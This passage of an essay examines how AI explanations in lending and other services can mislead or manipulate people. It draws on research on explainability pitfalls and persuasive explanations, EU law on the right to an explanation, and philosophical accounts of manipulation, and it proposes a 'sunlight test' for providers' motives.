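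*Explainability Pitfalls* (Ehsan and Riedl, 2021) describes similar harm that nobody intends. Its main example is the experiment in which people thought an AI agent was more intelligent when it gave numbers they did not understand. The numbers were the agent's ratings of its possible moves, given without reasons, and nobody told the participants what they meant. People with a background in AI associated numbers with logical thinking and believed they would be able to use them later. People without that background thought the agent was intelligent because they could not understand its numbers. The researchers had presented the numbers in good faith and expected neither reaction.

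Ehsan and Riedl warn that someone can turn a pitfall into a dark pattern by using it deliberately. The intention to manipulate can therefore come after the design. A bank might add SHAP values to its letters to be precise, discover that they impress customers who don't understand them, and keep them for that reason.

Poor explanations do not always benefit the provider, though. Martens and colleagues identify seven causes of bad explanations and illustrate each with credit scoring:

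| An explanation may be | Example |
|---|---|
| Unfaithful | It cites stable employment, which the model does not use |
| Irrelevant | It lists every feature, although most had no effect |
| Unstable | Running SHAP twice gives two different sets of important features |
| Incoherent | A customer with no technical knowledge receives SHAP values |
| Revealing | A counterfactual gives away the income threshold the bank uses |
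| Unnecessary | It lists 100 features when $200 more income would have been enough |
| Cherry-picked | It mentions income and leaves out that a man would have got the loan |

A bank might gain from an explanation that is cherry-picked or unfaithful. It gains little from an unstable one, which makes its model look arbitrary, and it loses from one that reveals a business secret. In another example, SHAP values for 20 features confuse a credit officer, who then ignores a model that would have improved the bank's lending. Some bad explanations must therefore come from carelessness or technical limits, so a researcher who finds one in use can't assume the provider chose it to win trust.

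### Explanations designed to reassure

Some researchers openly study how explanations can win customers. In *Why should I trust you?* (2024), Nizette, Hammedi and colleagues wanted to help companies design explanations that make consumers more willing to trust and accept AI services. They built websites for two invented companies. One recommended a health plan to 249 people, and the other recommended car insurance to 235. Some visitors received an explanation of about 55 words listing the main factors behind the recommendation. Others received a longer one (120 words for the health plan, 398 for the insurance) that also described the calculation.

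People who received the longer explanations felt that they understood the system better and felt more assured about it than people who received the short ones. The researchers had expected the opposite, because too much information can overwhelm people. In the insurance experiment, the longer explanation improved people's sense of understanding when it appeared automatically (average rating 3.88, compared with 3.62 for the short one), but not when they had to click a button to see it (3.59, compared with 3.64).

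In both experiments, how assured people felt predicted how competent they considered the system about three times as strongly as how well they felt they understood it. People who considered the system competent were more willing to accept the service, and those who accepted it were more willing to buy. These links are correlations, since the researchers varied only the explanations. Still, they suggest that a company interested in sales has more reason to reassure customers than to make them feel informed.

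Nizette and colleagues measured whether people felt they understood the system, not whether they did. The websites' analysis of visitors' data was fake, so there was no working system to understand. The extra assurance came from a description alone, and a company could write the same description for a poor system as for a good one.

Nizette and colleagues' advice to managers combines persuasion with openness. They recommend reassuring consumers, but also explaining the system's limitations and where its data come from. In a short 2025 version of the research, they describe the goal as explanations that "inform and also reassure consumers". A company could follow all of this advice honestly, but it could also follow only the part about reassurance.

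### Reasons to be honest, and what companies do

Accurate explanations can also make money for a provider. If an explanation shows a bank that its model relies on the time of day people apply, the bank can correct the model and make fewer bad loans. If an explanation helps an applicant find a mistake in her credit record, the bank can avoid turning away a good customer. Accurate explanations also help a bank satisfy its regulator, which may be worth more to it than making refused applicants slightly happier.

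Persuasion is also risky if people notice it. Chromik and colleagues expect dark patterns to annoy users and make them dismiss explanations altogether. In the research on chatbot apologies, participants trusted a chatbot less when its explanation sounded like an excuse. A bank that journalists caught giving false reasons could lose the trust even of customers who had never asked for an explanation. This risk deters a bank only if someone is likely to find out, and people are more likely to discover an invented reason than a true but carefully selected one.

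There is very little direct evidence of which of these incentives has more influence on companies. John-Mathews inferred companies' choices, Chromik and colleagues used hypothetical examples, and Nizette and colleagues used fictional companies. Woodcock and colleagues surveyed ten real symptom checkers, but their survey could show only what the explanations looked like, not why the companies had chosen them. Martens and colleagues list how often bad explanations occur among the questions still to be studied, and call for substantial fieldwork.

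Greene, Martens and colleagues (2023) noted in *Algorithmic Explanations as Ad Opportunities* that few companies offered consumers explanations of AI decisions, and suggested that companies had not found a way to earn money from them. This counts against the persuasion view, because if explanations dependably won customers, companies would have had good reason to offer them without waiting for a law. The observation may be out of date, however, because language models have since made fluent explanations cheap to produce.

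Greene and colleagues proposed selling advertising space beside explanations. For example, a job applicant who learns that knowing the programming language Python would have got her an interview might see an advertisement for a course. They warned that this could corrupt the explanations, since a provider might add unnecessary factors to attract more advertisers. The provider would profit from the applicant's attention whether or not she trusted the decision.

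### The right to an explanation in EU law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in fully automated decisions that significantly affect them. When Bordt and colleagues wrote in 2022, lawyers still disagreed about whether this included a right to an explanation. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union decided that it did.

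The case began when a mobile phone company in Austria refused a woman a €10-a-month contract after an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet rated her as not creditworthy. When she asked for the reasons, the agency told her that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting", and sent her a score indicating very good credit. The Vienna court that later heard the case saw clear signs that this information was false. The case is a rare documented example of a company apparently giving a customer a false account of an automated decision, but it does not show whether the agency meant to mislead her.

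The Court of Justice held that she had a right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. The explanation has to be concise and intelligible, so that she can express her view and contest the decision. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. The Court added that it could be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result, which amounts to a counterfactual explanation.

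"Actually applied" in effect requires an explanation to be faithful to the model. A bank that blames an applicant's income when its model ignored income does not meet this requirement, however reasonable the letter sounds. It is less clear whether a bank may send a true explanation chosen for its own benefit. The Court said that the right covers all relevant information about the procedure and principles, and a bank could hardly argue that its model's use of an applicant's sex was irrelevant. But an explanation must also be short, and the Court accepted counterfactuals, which exposed the sexism least in John-Mathews' experiment.

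### The AI Act

The GDPR right may not help an applicant if a bank employee makes the decision with advice from a model. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act covers such cases, because it applies to decisions that an organisation bases on the output of certain high-risk systems, including those that assess people's creditworthiness. Anyone seriously affected by such a decision can demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The article applies only where other EU law does not already provide this right.

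A court would probably interpret Article 86 as requiring a faithful explanation, even though the article does not explicitly require one, because a false account of the system's role could hardly be "meaningful". The Court of Justice interpreted similar wording in the GDPR this way. But the bank would still have some freedom to decide which elements were the "main" ones, and that freedom worries Bordt and colleagues.

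Article 86 was due to apply from 2 August 2026. According to the National Law Review, an amendment that came into force a few days earlier postponed the obligations for high-risk systems in areas such as credit and employment until 2 December 2027. Article 86 is separate from those obligations, but it applies only to systems that count as high-risk, so it is unclear whether applicants can use it before December 2027.

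Article 5 of the AI Act has prohibited certain uses of AI, including some forms of manipulation, since 2 February 2025. The ban on manipulation covers systems that use purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, but only if those techniques materially distort people's behaviour by impairing their ability to make an informed decision, and cause or are likely to cause significant harm. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an online guide to the Act's 2026 amendment, says the amendment cancelled nothing already in force and added two bans that apply from 2 December 2026.

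A lender might break this rule if its chatbot invented reasons to talk people into ruinous loans. A misleading refusal letter probably would not break it, unless the applicant could show that the letter had changed what she did and that this had seriously harmed her. The word "purposefully" would also make the rule hard to use against a company that had merely kept the explanation that drew the fewest complaints. Some explanations may therefore be manipulative in the moral sense without breaking Article 5, and an unfaithful explanation that does no significant harm does not break it.

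A faithfulness requirement also has little effect if nobody can check whether a company has met it. In the Austrian case, an expert appointed by the Vienna court recommended that the agency give the woman its formula and the value it had assigned to her for each factor. The expert also recommended giving her a list of scores the agency had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check its account. The agency objected that it had trade secrets to protect. MLex's *Individuals must get understandable information on credit-score workings, top EU court says* (2025) reports that a company with such an objection must now take it to an authority or court, which weighs the company's interests against the individual's. The woman had won a ruling against the agency in 2019, but the agency gave her no further information, and the city authorities declined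 to enforce the ruling. The Court of Justice did not decide the case until 2025.

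## When persuading by explanation becomes manipulation

Even if explanations persuade people to trust AI systems, that alone would be no reason to object to them. A doctor who uses accurate figures to persuade a patient to get vaccinated has done nothing wrong. Critics need to show that some explanations manipulate people, and whether they do depends on what manipulation is.

### Two accounts of manipulation

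The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2015), in *Fifty Shades of Manipulation*, calls an attempt to influence someone's choice manipulative to the extent that it does not sufficiently engage their capacity to reflect. "Sufficiently" is deliberately vague, because manipulation comes in degrees. Suppose officials warn people that their risk of dying from heart disease will triple unless they change their behaviour, and the risk would rise from 1 in 100,000 to 3 in 100,000. The warning is true, but Sunstein considers it mildly manipulative because "triple" frightens people more than the figures would. He also describes American banks that exploited people's strong dislike of losses by urging customers not to "lose" their overdraft protection, an expensive service.

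Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, define manipulation as hidden influence. The manipulator intentionally exploits a weakness in how someone makes decisions, in a way that person is not aware of and could not easily discover. Rational persuasion, by contrast, openly offers reasons the person can consider. Susser and colleagues treat deception as one kind of manipulation because planting a false belief influences someone covertly.

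The two accounts can conflict. If a screen flashed "You may be about to cost the bank $8,000" in red whenever a bank employee tried to overrule the credit model, the employee could see what the warning was for, so it would not be hidden influence. But it might still be manipulative in Sunstein's sense if fear kept employees from thinking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) raises a similar problem for hidden-influence accounts. Nagging and guilt trips are hard to miss, yet people commonly call them manipulation.

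Both accounts lead to the same verdict on most AI explanations. Users can see the explanation but rarely know why the provider chose it. If a bank adds SHAP values to its letters because numbers impress customers, it exploits a weakness they are probably unaware of and gives them little to reflect on. Both accounts also require intention, so a bank that misleads customers by mistake has not manipulated them.

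### True explanations with the wrong goal

Carli, Najjar and Calvaresi, in *Risk and Exposure of XAI in Persuasion and Argumentation*, apply the idea to AI systems designed to change people's behaviour. In their view, a persuasive system starts from the user's own goal and gives reasons the user is free to reject. They identify three cases in which an explanation manipulates the user instead of persuading them. The loan examples are invented.

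| Explanation | Goal | Loan example |
|---|---|---|
| Incorrect or biased | The one the user agreed to | The applicant wants to qualify next time, and the bank wants that too. It tells her that only a higher income would help, although paying off $3,000 of debt would also have been enough. |
| Correct | A different one | The bank truthfully tells her that less debt would have been enough, but it chose this reason to steer her towards its own expensive debt service. |
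| Incorrect or biased | A different one | The bank falsely tells her that only its debt service can make her eligible, because it wants the fee. |

The case of the correct explanation shows that a truthful explanation can still be manipulative. But that case depends on the user and the provider having agreed on a goal. Someone who installs a budgeting app may have agreed on one with its provider, but a refused loan applicant and her bank have not. The nearest substitute is the purpose she could reasonably think the bank's letter serves. If the letter appears to be advice on getting a loan, the bank should not secretly use it as an advertisement. If the bank openly says that it sells a debt service and that other companies do too, mentioning the service does not seem manipulative.

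Manipulation can't be defined as giving any incorrect explanation, because that would include a simple software error. Carli and colleagues accept that explanations can distort people's choices without bad faith, but they recommend judging providers by their techniques rather than the results. A provider that deliberately targets people's weaknesses is responsible for trying to manipulate them, even if they see through the attempt. By that standard, an honest mistake may need correcting but is not manipulation.

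Carli and colleagues also suggest adapting explanations to users' questions rather than to their personality profiles. A bank's chatbot could answer an applicant's question about her credit score by explaining how to correct it. If it instead inferred that she was anxious and chose the reason most likely to calm her, she would have trouble telling whether it was serving her interests or the bank's.

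### What is wrong with manufactured trust

The philosopher Onora O'Neill argues that we should want people to trust those who are trustworthy and no one else, rather than simply to trust more. An explanation that makes a bank's employees trust its credit model more is an improvement only if the model deserves that trust.

Cheon (2025), in *The Dual Nature of Explicability in AI Ethics*, likewise says that increasing people's trust may be good for business but is not in itself a moral reason to explain a system. The moral reason is to make sure their trust is warranted. Cheon adopts a definition on which a trustworthy party must be competent and responsive. A responsive party treats the fact that someone is relying on it as a strong reason to do what they are relying on it to do. A credit model can be competent but cannot be responsive, so Cheon applies the definition to the model together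 with the people and institutions around it. A bank that has an accurate model but ignores applicants who report errors in their data is competent but not trustworthy.

Manufactured trust comes from presentation, but good presentation can also increase trust by making the evidence easier to understand, as a clear chart of a model's errors may do for an employee. One way to tell the difference is to keep the presentation and remove the evidence, as in the experiment with "placebic" explanations, and see whether people's trust falls.

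A provider's explanations can create unwarranted trust without the provider manipulating anyone, as Ehsan and Riedl's examples of explainability pitfalls show. The provider is manipulating users once it notices this effect and starts to exploit it, even though they see the same screen as before.

Unwarranted trust does no immediate damage if the system happens to work. A bank employee who follows an excellent credit model because its decimals look scientific will make good decisions, and if nobody intended the decimals to impress, nobody has wronged the employee. But if employees based their trust on evidence, they might stop using the model if it got worse, which would give the bank a reason to maintain its quality. A provider that creates trust without evidence weakens this incentive.

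Manipulation also makes it harder to say that users exchange their trust for a service, because they might have refused if they had been able to judge the system properly. In *The Right Not To Be Manipulated*, Sunstein (2025) argues that some manipulation is a form of theft. The comparison fits a company that uses reassuring explanations to sell a useless service. It fits less well if the service is worth what users give for it, although they still didn't get a fair chance to decide that for themselves.

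### Deception, autonomy and harm

A manipulative explanation can deceive people, interfere with their ability to decide for themselves, and lead them to rely on a system that fails them. These wrongs often occur together, but each can occur alone.

Deceiving people means intentionally causing them to believe something false. Sunstein points out in *Manipulation* that this does not require a false statement. Someone selling a house can truthfully say that it has needed no repairs for ten years, knowing that it will soon need many. Similarly, a bank can truthfully cite a loan applicant's income as a reason for rejecting her so that she won't suspect that her sex also counted against her.

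For a case of deception alone, suppose the applicant already has a loan from elsewhere when the bank's letter arrives. The letter gives a false reason for the refusal. She believes it, so the bank has deceived her, but she makes no decision because of it and loses nothing.

A provider can interfere with people's autonomy even if everything it tells them is true. *Is Rational Manipulation Permissible?* (Breakey, 2023) describes a speaker who gives good reasons for a conclusion they believe, but withholds a fact the listener would consider important because the speaker thinks it would mislead the listener.

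Suppose an early version of a credit model did badly with self-employed applicants, but the supplier has fixed the fault and the model is now reliable. The supplier gives the bank's employees an accurate account of how the model works but leaves out the earlier fault, because it expects them to overreact. The employees correctly conclude that the model is reliable, and they make better decisions. Nobody has been harmed, and the supplier has not tried to make anyone believe anything false, but it has decided for the employees which facts they may consider. Breakey objects that listeners have not consented to this, and that speakers who do it are more convincing because they seem to be presenting the whole case.

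Breakey accepts some selection. A speaker may put the best reasons first, or leave something out for lack of time. What listeners have reason to expect also matters. Customers know that salespeople leave out a product's drawbacks, so they can look for those elsewhere. The employees might not be on their guard if the supplier calls its account an "explanation", because the word suggests that the supplier is informing them rather than selling to them.

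Whether the supplier has reduced the employees' autonomy is debatable. *Autonomy and online manipulation*, a reply to Susser and colleagues, argues that people can be manipulated and still be fully autonomous, and that a loss of autonomy has to be shown with evidence. The employees understand the reasons they were given and can still overrule the model. The supplier may have failed to respect their autonomy without taking it away.

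Explanations can cause harm without deceiving or disrespecting anyone. A bank might give its employees honest explanations of a model's advice, without intending to increase their trust, and find that they follow bad advice more often. Marusich and colleagues found this effect with explanations written in a neutral style. The bank might then refuse loans to people who would have repaid them. It has not manipulated anyone, though it may have been careless if it never checked how the explanations affected decisions.

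### In defence of persuasion

Every explanation leaves something out, so a provider cannot avoid influencing people. Defenders of "nudges", small changes in how choices are presented, make a similar point. A surgeon describing the risk of an operation must say that 90% of patients survive, that 10% die, or both in some order, and the choice can affect what patients decide.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a crowded subway train, where passengers can't help bumping into each other. This does not excuse a man who deliberately bumps a rival out of the door to make him late for a job interview. Likewise, a bank has to leave something out of its letter, but that does not excuse leaving out the applicant's sex to avoid a complaint.

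Persuasion with good reasons is easier to defend because it treats people as capable of weighing the reasons and rejecting them. Liu and colleagues recommend making an honest case for using a system, which treats users this way. Giving users an explanation without arguments would not necessarily be more respectful, since it might leave them unable to decide.

Failing to persuade people can also do harm. In Xu and colleagues' experiment with skin photographs, written explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's mistakes but still gave the best overall accuracy. A health service that rejected the explanations because of those mistakes would end up with more wrong judgements in total, and wrong judgements about melanoma can be fatal.

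The same trade-off can occur in lending. Suppose, using invented figures, that a bank receives 800 applications from salaried people and 200 from self-employed people. Its model is right for 90% of the salaried applicants and 40% of the self-employed ones, or 80% overall. A persuasive explanation makes employees follow the model 10 percentage points more often, whether it is right or wrong. The number of correct decisions in each group then changes by n × d × (2p − 1), where n is the number of applications, d is the 0.1 increase in how often employees follow the model, and p is the share of cases in which the model is right.

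| Applicants | n | p | Change in correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salaried | 800 | 0.9 | +64 |
| Self-employed | 200 | 0.4 | −4 |
| All | 1,000 | 0.8 | +60 |

The persuasive explanation produces 60 more correct decisions than no explanation, but it leaves self-employed applicants worse off. If the bank instead told employees where the model was weak, they might follow it 10 points more often for salaried applicants and 10 points less often for self-employed ones. That would produce 68 more correct decisions and leave neither group worse off. So the harm from underusing a good system is a reason to persuade people to use it, but it does not justify manipulating them when honest persuasion would work at least as well. Manipulation is easier to defend if employees ignore the honest explanation, but the provider would have to try that explanation first to find out.

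### When the provider decides what is good for the user

Sunstein imagines a manipulator who cares only about the people being manipulated, knows everything relevant and never makes mistakes. If people's welfare were all that mattered, there would be no reason to object to such a manipulator. But real manipulators usually know less about people's circumstances than those people do, and often have interests of their own. Those who only want to help could normally just give their reasons.

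Sunstein allows exceptions, such as emergencies and people who cannot make their own decisions. He also thinks frightening pictures on cigarette packets might be justified, even if manipulative, if they save many lives that plain facts would not.

A bank might sincerely believe that a refused applicant would be better off without a loan, and so write her a letter that dwells on the weakest figures in her application to make her give up on borrowing. But the bank may not know that she needs a car to keep her job, or that a relative has offered to help with the repayments. It also benefits if she feels too discouraged to complain, which makes it a poor judge of whether discouraging her is in her interest.

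A provider that wants people to trust its system has a similar conflict of interest. It may have better evidence about the system's accuracy than anyone else, but it also has a financial interest in concluding that people should use it. Outside tests could confirm that a credit model predicts defaults well, but not that a particular applicant should stop looking for a loan, because that depends on her needs and the risks she is willing to take.

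Consent can sometimes justify manipulation. Sunstein's example is an alcoholic who asks his wife to use any technique, including manipulation, to help him stop drinking. *Adjust for Trust* proposes explanations that make a stronger case for the model's advice when users seem too distrustful. A bank could ask its employees whether they want such explanations, and if they agreed, it would be helping them with a goal of their own. Using these explanations secretly, or relying on a sentence in a contract that nobody reads, would be much harder to justify.

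### Whether disclosure helps

A provider could also tell users how it is trying to influence them. On Susser and colleagues' account, this would largely solve the problem, because people who know about an influence can take it into account when they decide. Sunstein disagrees, arguing that customers could still object to subliminal advertisements in a cinema's films even if the cinema announced them. Carli and colleagues also warn that manipulation can work even when the manipulator has declared it.

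The persuasion knowledge model, which the marketing researchers Marian Friestad and Peter Wright proposed in 1994, suggests when disclosure might work. People learn over time how advertisers and salespeople try to influence them. When they recognise an attempt, they interpret the message differently and often discount it. A refused applicant who realises that her bank is trying to prevent a complaint may therefore read its letter as sceptically as she would an advertisement.

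People may not recognise an explanation as an attempt to persuade them, particularly if it comes from a friendly chatbot. In *Interactive XAI in AI-Augmented Decision-Making*, Lomo, Singh and Ray (2026) use the persuasion knowledge model to propose that interactive explanations make an AI system seem more human. This affects whether users think it is trying to help or persuade them, and so how much they rely on it. The researchers designed an experiment in which 100 people try to identify deceptive hotel reviews using either static or interactive explanations. In an earlier paper, *Interactive XAI and Appropriate Reliance*, Lomo and Singh (2025) expected dialogue to help people accept correct advice and reject incorrect advice. The newer paper warns that interactive explanations could persuade people unintentionally.

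A chatbot that seems human might remind users of a helpful colleague or a salesperson. In the loan experiment by He and colleagues, participants who used the language-model chatbot over-relied on the AI the most, which suggests that such chatbots do not automatically make people more sceptical. But the researchers did not measure what participants thought the chatbot was trying to do.

Disclosure can also make people too sceptical. An applicant who dismisses everything in the bank's letter may ignore a true and useful reason, and she has no other source to turn to. The bank would help her more by telling her what it selected and why. For example, it could write: "We have listed only the factors you can change. Our model used others, and we will send you the full list if you ask." Unlike a general notice that the bank uses AI, this would tell her that the explanation is incomplete and how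 to get the rest.

### A test for manipulation

Breakey argues that withholding important facts fails a "sunlight test" because it works only if the listener doesn't know about it. Readers can apply a similar test to any AI explanation by asking whether it would still win the user's trust if the user knew why the provider chose it.

| What the provider did | Why | Would trust survive if the user knew? |
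|---|---|---|
| Mentioned income first | The applicant has a chance of changing it | Probably |
| Mentioned only income | Mentioning her sex would invite a complaint | No |
| Added SHAP values | Employees can use them to find errors in the data | Probably |
| Added SHAP values | Customers trust numbers they do not understand | Probably not |

The same explanation can pass or fail the test depending on why the provider chose it, so reading the text is not enough. Someone also has to find out how the provider made the choice, for example by asking which versions it tried and what it measured. A bank that compared several letters and kept the one that drew the fewest complaints would have trouble defending that choice to the recipients.

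Researchers could test for manipulation by telling some users why the provider chose the explanation and comparing their trust with that of users who weren't told. Since mentioning any motive might make people suspicious, the researchers should tell a third group about an innocent one. If trust fell sharply only among users who learned the provider's real motive, the explanation's effect probably depended on hiding it.

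The test can give the wrong answer when users judge badly. Some people will keep trusting a system whatever they learn about the provider's motives, and others will reject a good explanation because they dislike banks. The test also covers only the reasons for choosing an explanation. A bank that honestly believed in a poor model could reveal all its reasons and keep its employees' trust, but the employees would still need the model's record to discover that the model was often wrong.
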